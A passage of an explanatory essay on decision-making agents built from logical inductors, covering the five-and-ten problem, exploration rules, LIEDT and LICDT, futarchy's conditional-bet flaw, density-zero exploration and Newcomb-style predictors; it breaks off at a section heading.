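# Decision-making with logical inductors and the conflict with updatelessness

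## Logical inductors and the decision theories they are combined with

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in 2016. Over roughly the next five years, they and others tried to build agents that use these probabilities to choose actions, and published most of that work as forum posts. They were trying to work out how an agent should act when it has not finished computing either the consequences of its actions or its own choice.

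Textbook decision theory avoids this problem by treating the agent as separate from its surroundings. The agent has a function from actions to outcomes, evaluates it for each action and picks the action with the best outcome. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that has no such function because it is part of the environment it acts on, and its action is one more fact about that environment. If the agent is a deterministic program, its source code makes all but one action logically impossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for such agents needs counterpossibles, which are claims about what would follow if something logically impossible were true.

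### Logical uncertainty

Someone can know exactly which program a computer is running and still not know what it will print. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives two ways this can happen. The program's input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see, which they can learn only by looking. Or the program may compute the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi, which the person has not worked out but could by thinking for longer. The second case is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth logic already fixes but which the reasoner has not yet computed.

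Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about logical facts. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact even. Then "1+1=2" implies that it is even, because any statement implies a truth of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure that the digit is even as it is that 1+1=2. To obey the laws of probability in full, a reasoner would have to know every theorem already. An agent can have its own source code, and even the source code of its world, and still not know what either will output.

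### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues model the reasoner as a market that runs through an endless series of stages. A slow theorem prover, the deductive process, supplies a growing list of proved statements. At stage $n$ the list might hold every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The inductor also sets a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 on every statement $\phi$ at each stage $n$. A share in $\phi$ is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents amounts to a probability of 50%.

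Traders are betting strategies that buy or sell shares at each stage $n$ at the current prices, based on the prices so far. A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, and it is efficient if its strategy can be computed in time polynomial in $n$. Its holdings at stage $n$ have a possible value for each assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with what the deductive process has proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all stages, are bounded below but not above, which means it stands to make unlimited profit from limited risk. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and any computable sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

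Suppose a market priced "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share at every stage. If the sentence were proved at stage $t$, the trader would have about $t/2$ dollars at risk until then, and would make a sure profit of 50 cents on every later share, without limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot have such prices. The same argument applies to any mathematical regularity that an efficient procedure can detect, because if prices never came to reflect it, some trader could keep profiting from it.

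Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. They also note that their algorithm is impractical and is not a decision-making algorithm, in that it cannot choose which questions to spend computing time on. An agent that uses a logical inductor therefore needs a separate method for making choices.

### What the guarantees cover

Logical inductors learn statistical patterns in statements that are too hard to check. An example is the statement that digit number Ack($n$,$n$) of pi is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function. The statement is quick to write down, but Ack grows so fast that for all but the smallest $n$ the statement cannot feasibly be checked by stage $n$. Suppose that no efficient rule, even one that consults the inductor's own prices, can pick out a subsequence of these statements in which sevens are more or less common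 than one in ten. Then the price of the $n$th statement at stage $n$ approaches 10%. Much later, once the deductive process has settled the digit, the price of that statement goes to 0 or 1. In the same way, the statement that such a digit is even gets a price near 50% before the digit is settled, so the digit's parity can serve as a logical coin, a hard-to-compute mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss. The theorem takes this unpredictability as a premise, and the examples assume that the digits of pi satisfy it.

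The other property is that an inductor comes to have accurate probabilities about its own current probabilities. For large $n$, the inductor at stage $n$ assigns the statement "$P_n(\phi_n)$ lies between 0.6 and 0.7" a probability near 1 if it is true and near 0 if it is false, except when $P_n(\phi_n)$ is within a vanishing margin of 0.6 or 0.7. This exception prevents a paradox. Some statements are true exactly when the inductor gives them a probability below 80% at stage $n$, so a probability near 1 would make them false and a probability near 0 would make them true. The inductor's probabilities for such statements converge to 80%, so closely that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 80% they will fall on.

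This self-knowledge both helps and hinders an agent. If the agent picks its action by comparing numbers from stage $n$, then stage $n$ can usually predict the action before the agent takes it. The action is hard to predict only when the options are nearly tied.

Both properties hold in the limit. When Garrabrant and colleagues write that an inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner", they mean that for any margin of error there is some stage after which the prices stay within it. They put no bound on when that stage comes. A logical inductor would still be one if every price on the 23rd day were set to zero, because changes on finitely many days don't affect whether it meets the criterion. Nor can any computable function bound the time that an inductor needs to bring each provable statement above a given probability. Such a function would make it possible to decide which statements are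 provable, which is impossible for theories strong enough to describe computation. An early stage may therefore give nearly arbitrary probabilities, which is a weakness for any proposal that has an early stage make important choices.

### Expectations and conditional expectations

To choose between actions, an agent needs expected utilities as well as probabilities. Let $X$ be a quantity that some computation determines, with a value between 0 and 1. The expectation of $X$ at stage $n$ is

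$$E_n(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} P_n(X > i/n),$$

the average price of the statements "$X$ is more than 0", "$X$ is more than $1/n$" and so on up the scale. If stage 4 is certain that $X$ is 0.6, it prices the statements for 0, 0.25 and 0.5 at 1 and the statement for 0.75 at 0, and the expectation comes out at 0.75. With the same certainty at stage 100 it is 0.60. Rescaling takes care of utilities that run over some other bounded range.

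The probability of $\phi$ given $\psi$ is the price of "$\phi$ and $\psi$" divided by the price of $\psi$. The definition caps this ratio at 1 because prices at an early stage may not yet respect the logic of "and". For example, the conjunction might be priced at 12% and $\psi$ at 1%, which would give a conditional probability of 1200% without the cap. Using conditional prices in the formula for $E_n$ gives the conditional expectation $E_n(X \mid \psi)$.

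Traders can bet on conditional probabilities with ordinary shares. To bet on $\phi$ given $\psi$ at a price of $q$, a trader buys one share of "$\phi$ and $\psi$" and sells $q$ shares of $\psi$. When $q$ is the market's own conditional probability, the sale pays for the purchase, so the bet costs nothing to enter. If $\psi$ turns out true, the trader gains $1-q$ when $\phi$ is true and loses $q$ when it is false. If $\psi$ turns out false, all the shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. A market with a foolish conditional probability therefore loses money on these bets only if the condition sometimes comes true.

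The problem is worse when the deductive process refutes $\psi$, because the price of $\psi$ then goes to 0, where the ratio is undefined. *Logical Induction* sets the conditional probability to 1 in this case by convention, but $E_n(X \mid \psi)$ is then also 1 for every $X$, so it carries no information about $X$. Garrabrant and colleagues did prove that conditioning an inductor on $\psi$ gives an inductor for the old axioms with $\psi$ added. That is reassuring only if the enlarged set of axioms is consistent, and a false statement about what a program outputs makes it inconsistent. For an agent, counterpossibilities include every action it does not take, and a shorter version of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), says it is unclear whether inductors have good beliefs about counterpossibilities.

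### An endless sequence of problems

$U_n$ is the utility in problem $n$, and $A_n$ is the action of the agent that uses stage $n$ of the inductor. Both are outputs of programs. The agent's program uses $P_n$ and $E_n$ and returns an action. The program for $U_n$ contains the agent's program, or something that depends on it, and returns a number. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) sets up the five-and-ten problem with a logical inductor. The agent returns 5 or 10, and its utility is the number it returns, so $U_n = A_n$. Harder problems might run the agent's program twice, or include a predictor, a part of the environment that forecasts the action and sets payoffs based on the forecast. In every case, "$A_n = 10$" is a mathematical statement, and the inductor assigns it a probability as it does any other.

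Results in this area concern what the agent does as $n$ grows in an infinite sequence of such problems. This is largely because the logical induction criterion allows any prices over finitely many stages, so it implies nothing about what an agent will do in any single problem, such as the 17th.

Strategies are also easier to judge over a sequence of problems than in a single one. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, a forum post, discusses payments that depend on whether a digit of pi is odd or even. In a single problem, only one parity is logically possible, so it is hard to make sense of the claim that a strategy would have paid off had the digit been different. If the problems use consecutive digits of pi, each strategy has an average payoff that can be compared with the others. The post therefore represents a decision problem as a computation that takes no input and outputs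 a number, and a sequence of problems as a function that generates them.

In this setting, the inductor can learn from earlier problems only if they resemble the later ones and their outcomes eventually reach the deductive process. A decision that comes up once, with nothing like it before, has no guarantee.

### Evidential, causal and updateless decision theory

Evidential decision theory picks the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. According to the forum essay *coherent care*, the theory needs only probability and utility. This makes it the easiest one to combine with an inductor, since the conditional expected utility of an action $a$ is $E_n(U_n \mid A_n = a)$.

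Causal decision theory scores an action by what it would cause and ignores what it merely indicates. In addition to probabilities, this requires an account of cause and effect, which theorists have formalized in many ways. With logical inductors, the results of exploration steps serve as a substitute for that account. On these steps, the agent takes an action to gain information, not because the action looks best.

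Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent and its exact copy each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because if the agent cooperates, so does its copy. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because neither choice causes the other.

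Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in the 2009 forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An updateless agent follows the policy its earlier self would have committed to, which is the one that looked best before it learned anything. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do for each thing the agent might learn. The name covers a family of proposals, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies several of them.

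Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the updateless idea with a card game. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces a probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob's own penalties make it best for him to announce what he believes. If Alice draws a low card, she will want to show it, since she then loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time, so an updateless Alice hides even a low card.

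Dai's post treated logical uncertainty as an open problem and assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply beliefs about the consequences of its choices. A logical inductor is a natural candidate for that subroutine. However, Demski and Garrabrant observe that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations, and the early stages of an inductor lack this foresight. In 2019 they still listed logical updatelessness, being updateless about the results of computations as well as about observations of the world, as a major open problem in decision theory.

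## How a logical-inductor agent chooses, and why it needs exploration steps

The simplest way to build an agent from a logical inductor is to use evidential decision theory and take the action $a$ with the largest $E_n(U_n \mid A_n = a)$. Without modification, this rule can fail when the agent chooses between five dollars and ten.

### The five-and-ten problem

The agent takes either 5 or 10, and its payoff is the amount it takes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* divides the payoffs by ten to keep utilities between 0 and 1, so taking 5 is worth 0.5 and taking 10 is worth 1. The agent takes 5 if $E_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5)$ is greater than $E_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10)$, and otherwise takes 10. It ought to settle on 10 as $n$ grows, but Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors it settles on 5.

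The construction follows the usual recipe for a logical inductor, except that a single trader starts with most of the wealth. At every stage this trader spends all of it on conditional bets. Some hold $E_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5)$ near 0.5, which is accurate. The others hold $E_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10)$ near 0, which is badly wrong, but no other trader has enough money to correct it. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes 5. Every bet conditional on its taking 10 is then void, so the trader gets its money back for the next stage.

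Suppose the trader bets against "$U_n$ is more than 0.5" given $A_n = 10$, at a conditional price of 2 cents. It sells one share of "$A_n = 10$ and $U_n$ is more than 0.5" and buys 0.02 shares of "$A_n = 10$". If the agent took 10, the trader would owe a dollar on the first and collect 2 cents on the second, a loss of 98 cents. But the agent takes 5, so both statements are false and no money changes hands. A better-informed trader who took the other side would make 98 cents if the agent took 10. That bet is void too, so the better-informed trader never gains wealth from the mistaken one.

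This assumes that the deductive process works out $A_n$ and $U_n$ by stage $n+1$. If that takes longer, the wealthy trader can use the same trick on rounds spaced further apart.

The construction proves that the logical induction criterion permits the failure, but it doesn't show how often an inductor would fail without a trader designed to cause it. A commenter on the post asked whether that trader was representative of the difficulty. The researcher Sam Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyze precisely, so people often have to use something like worst-case analysis. Eisenstat expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question.

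### When the agent can prove its payoffs

Eisenstat also pointed out that a modest change to the inductor handles this particular example. The agent's mistake contradicts something very easy to prove, namely that if $A_n = 10$ then $U_n = 1$. The changed inductor gives probability 1 to every statement already proved, and is propositionally consistent, meaning that its prices at each stage respect "and", "or" and "not". The price of "$A_n = 10$ and $U_n$ is not 1" must therefore be 0, so as long as the price of "$A_n = 10$" is above zero, $E_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10)$ is 1, however much money the wealthy trader has. An ordinary logical inductor might meet these conditions only in the limit.

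Eisenstat explains, however, that the example is only an illustration. Logical-inductor agents are meant for problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove any statement of the form "if $A_n = a$ then $U_n = u$" and must generalize from experience.

Suppose the 10 is replaced with a sealed box whose contents depend on a computation far too long to finish by stage $n$. Nine boxes in ten hold 10 dollars and the rest are empty. The inductor may later work out what was in each box the agent left closed, and it will learn that most boxes are full. But the wealthy trader is betting on what the box holds *if the agent opens it*. It can keep betting that the agent would open only empty boxes, even though 90% of all boxes are full. A closed box cannot settle that bet, and propositional consistency does not rule it out.

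### The same fault in conditional prediction markets

Anyone who makes decisions by conditional bets can run into this. Futarchy, a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, would make decisions with prediction markets whose bets are void unless a particular decision goes ahead. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), gives the example of Tesla's board deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. The board could run two markets on Tesla's future stock price, one in which bets are void unless it fires Musk and one in which they are void unless it keeps him. It would then choose the option whose market has the higher price.

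A rich bettor who wants Musk to stay could bet heavily that the stock will collapse if he goes. If the board then keeps him, the bettor gets a refund and can use the same money to influence the next decision. People who work on logical inductors have called this the "futarchy exploit", and a comment under Dynomight's post raises much the same worry about a wealthy manipulator. In an ordinary prediction market, better-informed traders would gradually win the manipulator's money, but here they can't because the bets never settle.

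Dynomight's own argument doesn't depend on a manipulator. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has a market in contracts that pay a dollar on heads. When trading closes, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the other market. Coin A is the better choice, but a buyer may reasonably pay more for a contract on coin B if other traders are likely to find out which way it lands. If it always lands heads, its price goes up and the contract pays. If it always lands tails, its price goes down and the buyer gets a refund. The price of B is an estimate of its chance of landing heads *when the market picks it*, which is higher than 59%.

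Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market and revealed coin B's nature a day before the close. Traders bid B well above A before the reveal, but prices were right by the end. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson accepts that the early prices are biased and that a variant by Dynomight keeps the bias until the close. He replies that the bias arises only when prices form, then information arrives, and then the decision is made. Organizers can avoid that order by letting insiders trade and by announcing the time of the decision just before it. If they don't know when they will decide, they can run a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as an option.

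These are sensible answers to the coin example, but they don't help with the five-and-ten problem, because no information arrives there between the prices and the decision. The agent computes its action directly from the prices, and the wealthy trader can still make a false forecast without losing money. Using prices conditional on decisions made at random, which Hanson also mentions, helps with both problems.

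Computer scientists had already shown that something like this is necessary. Chen, Kash and colleagues note in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011) that a decision maker can score only the forecasts about the action it takes, so a forecaster can gain more from some actions than from others and have a reason to misreport. They call a decision market strictly proper if honest forecasting is always the unique best strategy. Their theorem, as restated in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), is that a market that bases its decision on prices is strictly proper if and only if the decision is random and every action has a non-zero chance.

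The 2021 paper also describes a way around the theorem. If experts submit their forecasts at the same time, without seeing each other's, they can't be sure which action will follow. Under some technical conditions, this uncertainty replaces randomness, and the decision rule can be deterministic. A logical inductor's traders don't have that uncertainty. Prices at stage $n$ usually predict the agent's action quite well, so the agent has to do something its own inductor cannot predict.

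### A sentence that triggers exploration

The usual repair is to choose a small number $\varepsilon$, such as 1%, and write a self-referential statement $S_n$ for each stage:

$$S_n \leftrightarrow P_n(S_n) < \varepsilon.$$

$S_n$ is true exactly when its probability at stage $n$ is below $\varepsilon$. The agent explores on the rounds where $S_n$ is true. To check whether it is, the agent only has to compute the stage-$n$ probabilities and compare that of $S_n$ with $\varepsilon$.

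The inductor has much more trouble predicting $S_n$, because the sentence is paradoxical in the same way as the statements with the 80% threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues' result for such statements implies that the price of $S_n$ converges to $\varepsilon$ and that traders cannot profit by guessing which side of $\varepsilon$ the price will fall on. No other polynomial-time predictor can do much better than always forecasting $\varepsilon$, because a trader could copy the forecasts of one that did and profit from them.

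This also means that the agent explores on about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds, provided that traders learn the results soon enough to act on them. If $S_n$ were true more often than that in the long run, traders could profit by buying it at about $\varepsilon$ every time, and if it were true less often, they could profit by selling it.

On an exploration step, the agent takes the action that it least expects of itself given that it is exploring, which is the $a$ with the lowest $P_n(A_n = a \mid S_n)$. If it has neglected an action on past exploration steps, the inductor comes to give that action a low conditional probability, and the agent then takes it. This evens out the choices, so the agent takes each of the $|A|$ available actions with a long-run frequency of at least $\varepsilon/|A|$.

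With two actions and $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the agent in the five-and-ten problem explores 10 about once every 200 rounds. Each time, the wealthy trader loses 98 cents on every bet like the one above, and the traders on the other side collect it. Because its wealth is finite and the exploration never stops, the trader eventually can't hold the price down. From then on the agent takes 10, except on the 0.5% of rounds where it explores 5. Its average utility is then 0.9975, out of a maximum of 1.

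### LIEDT and LICDT

Two decision rules use this exploration mechanism. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have discussed both since shortly after logical induction was introduced, mostly as baselines for better proposals. On a round where $S_n$ is true, an agent using either rule takes the action it least expects to take. On every other round, the two rules score the actions differently.

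- **LIEDT**, the evidential form, takes the action with the highest $E_n(U_n \mid A_n = a)$.
- **LICDT**, the causal form, takes the action with the highest $E_n(U_n \mid A_n = a \wedge S_n)$, which is the expected utility given that the agent takes $a$ while exploring.

LICDT treats exploration steps as a randomized trial. When an agent acts for its own reasons, its action may correlate with other things that depend on those reasons, such as the choice of an exact copy of the agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma. An action the agent takes while exploring is supposed to lack these correlations. Exploration also keeps both conditional expectations well defined, since the conditions keep coming true and their prices stay above zero. Under both rules, the agent adds its observations to the deductive process and acts on what it has learned, so neither rule is updateless.

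In practice the two rules are similar. Once the agent in the five-and-ten problem has settled on 10, it takes 5 only when exploring. Conditioning on "$A_n = 5$" is then almost the same as conditioning on "$A_n = 5$ and $S_n$", so the two rules give 5 the same score. Their scores for 10 could differ only if 10 paid differently when the agent chose it deliberately than when it explored. That can happen if part of the environment responds to how the agent reached its choice, as the predictor that sets the payoffs in Newcomb's problem might.

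Suppose that the utility depends only on which action the agent takes, in a way that does not change with $n$ or with the agent, and that no two actions have the same utility. Then LIEDT and LICDT both converge to taking the best action on every round that is not an exploration step.

Counting exploration steps, the agent takes every action with a frequency of at least $\varepsilon/|A|$, so a trader who kept betting on a wrong utility for any action would lose without limit. The inductor's estimates therefore become arbitrarily accurate. Once every error is less than half the smallest gap between two utilities, the estimates rank the actions correctly. The proof assumes that no two actions have the same utility, so this gap is never zero. In the five-and-ten problem the gap is 0.5, so errors below 0.25 are small enough.

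This is a weak theorem, since a simple trial-and-error learner would also find the best action under these conditions, but it still doesn't hold for the bare rule.

### The chicken rule

Before logical induction, researchers had found the same problem in agents that reason by proof. Such an agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $a$, my utility is $u$" and takes the action with the best utility it can prove. An "if" statement with a false first half is true, so an agent that could prove it won't take 10 could also prove that taking 10 gives it nothing, and then it would have no reason to take 10.

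The chicken rule prevents this by making the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. Suppose it proved that it won't take 10. It would then take 10, and its axioms are strong enough to follow a finite computation, so they would also prove that it takes 10. The axioms would then be inconsistent. Therefore, if the axioms are consistent, the agent never finds such a proof and never has to act on the rule. Having the rule is still enough to give the agent meaningful answers about the actions it does not take.

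Exploration in a logical-inductor agent uses the same idea but weakens "proves that it won't" to "thinks it very unlikely that it will". In Garrabrant's own repair of the five-and-ten agent, the agent takes any action whose probability has fallen below $\varepsilon$, without using a separate sentence $S_n$. This agent takes 10 on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds. The advantage of using $S_n$ is that the agent can condition on exploring, as LICDT requires.

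Unlike a proof-based agent, the logical-inductor agent has to carry out its threat to take improbable actions. It can remain unprovable forever that an agent won't take an action, even if the agent never takes it. But an inductor cannot keep giving a probability of 1% to something that never happens, because traders would profit by selling it. In the comments on Garrabrant's post, a reader suggested a way to keep the probabilities up without real exploration. Before each decision, the inductor would add traders with enough money to bet on every action and keep its probability above $\varepsilon$. Eisenstat replied that the wealthy trader would still lose no money, because its bets are void unless the agent actually takes the action, whatever the action's market probability.

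Another commenter noted that a proof-based agent doesn't need the chicken rule if it has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. On this view, the five-and-ten problem comes from approximating ideal reasoning with limited computation. Eisenstat was interested in carrying over more ideas from the proof-based setting, but suspected that learning from experience was a different kind of problem that would need new ideas.

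### What exploration costs

Exploration in the five-and-ten problem costs a quarter of a cent per dollar. But Garrabrant warned in the same post that taking a bad action with probability $\varepsilon$ could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. *Musings on Exploration*, a self-described polemic posted on a forum, gives examples of actions that no agent should explore, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting its own source code with random bits. If an agent took such an action on a random 0.5% of rounds, it would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding the action for 1,000 rounds.

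This drawback doesn't show up in the setting where people study logical-inductor agents, because each round has its own utility $U_n$ and nothing the agent does on one round can ruin later ones. *Musings on Exploration* objects that this setting assumes there are no traps, which are mistakes the agent can never undo, although the real world has many.

One reply to the post defends exploration by arguing that an agent can learn mostly from the exploration steps of similar but simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size $10^{1000}$ could simulate one of size $10^{999}$ facing the same choice. Each agent would then have only a small chance of causing a disaster by exploring. The post's author answered that learning from other agents doesn't make an agent explore any less. Under the standard rule, it still explores infinitely often, which seems true as long as $\varepsilon$ stays fixed.

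Making $\varepsilon$ smaller reduces the danger but worsens the estimates. A conditional probability is a ratio, and when the condition is rare, a small error in the numerator becomes a large error in the result. If the price of "$A_n = 10$" is 0.005, an error of 0.001 in the price of "$A_n = 10$ and $U_n$ is more than 0.5" shifts the conditional probability by 0.2. Decision markets have a similar problem. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that an organizer can make a bad action as unlikely as it likes, but the rewards then vary widely and the organizer's worst-case losses become large. To keep forecasters honest about an action it takes one time in a thousand, the organizer has to pay about a thousand times as much when it takes that action.

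*Musings on Exploration* favors an agent that explores only when it expects the information to be worth the cost and does not expect to fall into a trap. The post models this agent on AIXI, an idealized learner that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. But AIXI has its own version of the five-and-ten failure, which Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter described in 2015. If it initially gives enough weight to a world where any departure from a certain course of action leads to permanent misery, it will never depart from that course or find out that it was wrong. The post suggests that such an agent could defer to a human early on, and argues that safer evidence could later rule out most false alarms. For example, small nuclear tests give some idea of what a full arsenal would do.

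More recent work has not solved this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies AIXI-like agents that are part of their own environment, calls these self-protecting beliefs dogmatic and suggests they could be even harder to dislodge in such agents. One known remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. With this method, an AIXI agent that is separate from its environment can behave optimally in the long run. Adapting the method to embedded agents is still future work, and the paper says that overcoming dogmatic beliefs while exploring safely is a critical open challenge.

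### Letting the exploration rate fall to zero

If no mistake is permanent, the agent can at least reduce its losses from exploration over time. *Density zero exploration*, a forum post describing an idea of Garrabrant's, replaces the fixed $\varepsilon$ with a rate that falls towards zero. The share of rounds on which the agent takes the best action then approaches 100%. The difficult part is lowering the rate slowly enough that a wealthy trader still runs out of money.

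An exploration rate of $2^{-n}$ on round $n$ falls too fast. The rates add up to 1 over all rounds, so the agent explores only finitely many times, and a rich enough trader can absorb the losses and keep deterring the agent from a good action. A rate of $1/n$ looks better because it also goes to zero but its sum diverges. It falls slowly enough to defeat a trader who tries this on every round, but exploration is very sparse. The agent explores about 14 times in the first million rounds, compared with 10,000 at a fixed rate of 1%.

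But the trader can choose to attack only on certain rounds, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The exploration rate on its $k$th attack is then $2^{-k}$, so the rates over all its attacks again have a finite sum. If those rounds are the important ones, the agent gets them wrong forever. The agent therefore needs exploration rates whose sum is infinite over every infinite set of rounds that an efficient trader could pick out.

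Garrabrant's solution is to spread the exploration over all of these sets at once. Choose a computable probability distribution $p$ that gives every efficiently computable set $X$ of rounds some positive weight $p(X)$. Let $X_n$ be $1/k$ if round $n$ is the $k$th member of $X$, and 0 if $n$ is not in $X$. On round $n$ the agent explores with probability

$$\sum_X p(X)\, X_n.$$

For the powers of 2, the rate on the $k$th attack is now at least $p(X)/k$ rather than $2^{-k}$. However small $p(X)$ is, these rates add up to infinity, as they do for any other set the trader might choose. The overall rate still goes to zero, because each $X_n$ does and the weights add up to 1.

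This argument works only if the agent explores infinitely often when its exploration rates add up to infinity. This needs a proof because the exploration is only pseudorandom. The natural proof is by contradiction. If exploration stopped, a trader could keep selling shares in the statement that the agent will explore. Each sale would bring in about the exploration rate and never require a payout, so the trader would make unlimited money, which no logical inductor allows.

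*A difficulty with density zero exploration* shows that this proof has a gap when exploration results take a long time to arrive. If the trader sells on every round, its unsettled sales accumulate and its possible losses have no limit, so its profits don't count as exploitation. If it waits for each result before selling again, it may trade so rarely that its total income stays finite. With a fixed $\varepsilon$, waiting would do no harm, because every sale brings in about $\varepsilon$.

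The post's author later removed the difficulty by assuming that the agent always learns whether it explored on round $n$ within a delay it can compute efficiently in advance. The trader can then choose rounds far enough apart that each result arrives before the next sale. Garrabrant's weighted rates also sum to infinity over these rounds, however sparse they are, so the trader can wait for each result and still earn without limit.

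## Why unpredictable exploration fails against predictors

Lowering the exploration rate reduces how much the agent loses by exploring, but it doesn't change what the agent learns from it. Even the agent's own inductor can't predict exploration steps, so the agent learns what happens when it takes an action that nobody expected. The result can be very different when the agent takes the same action reliably. For example, a person may profit from breaking a promise once without warning, but nobody will accept their promises once they are known for breaking them.

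*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats this as a larger problem than the risk of disastrous actions. An exploring agent can take an action either because that action has the highest expected utility or because the exploration clause has triggered. Garrabrant observes that these two routes may differ in computing time and, more importantly, in how predictable they make the action, which matters when a predictor sets the payoffs.

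### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a short version. An agent receives one box whatever it does, and can also take a second box containing a small sum of money. A highly accurate predictor has already put a large sum in the first box if it predicted that the agent would leave the second, and otherwise has left the first box empty. The agent knows these rules but not the prediction. Philosophers call leaving the second box "one-boxing" and taking it "two-boxing".

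Nozick saw two plausible ways to reason about this. The first is that if the agent takes both boxes, the predictor has probably foreseen it, so the agent probably gets only the small sum. This favors one-boxing, and it is how an agent using evidential decision theory is supposed to reason. The second is that the money is already in place, so whatever the first box holds, the agent gets more by taking both. An agent using causal decision theory reasons this way and two-boxes.

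In the standard problem the participant is a human being, as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) makes explicit, and the story can leave the predictor's method vague. When the agent and the predictor are both programs, the problem has to specify what the predictor computes. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, used this utility function:

$$U_n = 10\,P_n(A_n = 1) - I(A_n = 1).$$

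$A_n = 1$ means that the agent one-boxes and $A_n = 2$ that it two-boxes. $I(A_n = 1)$ is 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 if it doesn't. The first box holds up to 10 units, in proportion to the probability that stage $n$ assigns to one-boxing. The agent gives up 1 unit if it leaves the second box. This predictor is fallible. It uses the same stage of the same inductor as the agent, so it can predict the agent only as well as the agent can predict itself.

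Write $p$ for $P_n(A_n = 1)$. For large $n$ the inductor knows its own current probabilities, so it treats $p$ as a known number. Exploration keeps both conditional expectations well defined, and they approach

$$E_n(U_n \mid A_n = 1) = 10p - 1, \qquad E_n(U_n \mid A_n = 2) = 10p.$$

Two-boxing is better by 1 for any value of $p$, so LIEDT, the evidential rule, converges to two-boxing on every non-exploration round. LICDT also conditions on exploration, but this does not change $p$ either, so it converges to the same choice.

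If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and there are two actions, the agent explores each on about 1% of rounds, so $p$ is about 0.99 for an agent that normally one-boxes and 0.01 for one that normally two-boxes.

| Normal action | $p$ | Payoff when it one-boxes | Payoff when it two-boxes | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0.99 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 8.91 |
| Two-boxing | 0.01 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

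An agent that starts out one-boxing gets 9.9 instead of 8.9 whenever it explores two-boxing. It concludes that an unexpected two-boxing is worth an extra unit, so it starts to two-box deliberately. The inductor soon predicts this, $p$ falls, and the first box is nearly empty from then on. Exploring one-boxing doesn't help the agent recover, because an unexpected one-boxing now earns −0.9 instead of 0.1. The agent's estimates are accurate throughout, but it averages 0.09 per round when it could have averaged 8.91.

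Garrabrant had published a similar example in which the agent chooses between the actions 5 and 10, with utility $U_n = (A_n + 100\,P_n(A_n = 5))/1000$. Taking the 10 instead of the 5 adds 0.005 to the agent's utility, while being predicted with certainty to take the 5 adds 0.100. Leaving exploration aside, an agent that always took the 5 would get 0.105 per round, and one that always took the 10 would get 0.010. The exploring agent still converges to taking the 10.

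On any given round the prediction is fixed and two-boxing yields 1 unit more, so a defender of causal decision theory could reply that the agent is making no mistake. But the prediction is low because of the rule the agent follows, and over many rounds the agent loses 8.82 units per round by following it. Someone choosing which agent to build would want the one that one-boxes. This is uncomfortable for supporters of evidential decision theory, who expected an agent following their theory to one-box.

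Exploring in a way that the predictor can foresee would show the agent what happens when it one-boxes predictably, but it would also bring back the five-and-ten problem. This predictor has the same information as the agent's own inductor, so the inductor would also foresee which action the agent is about to take. The probabilities of the other actions would fall towards zero, and the agent would again have no reliable estimates for them.

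### A predictor that foresees exploration

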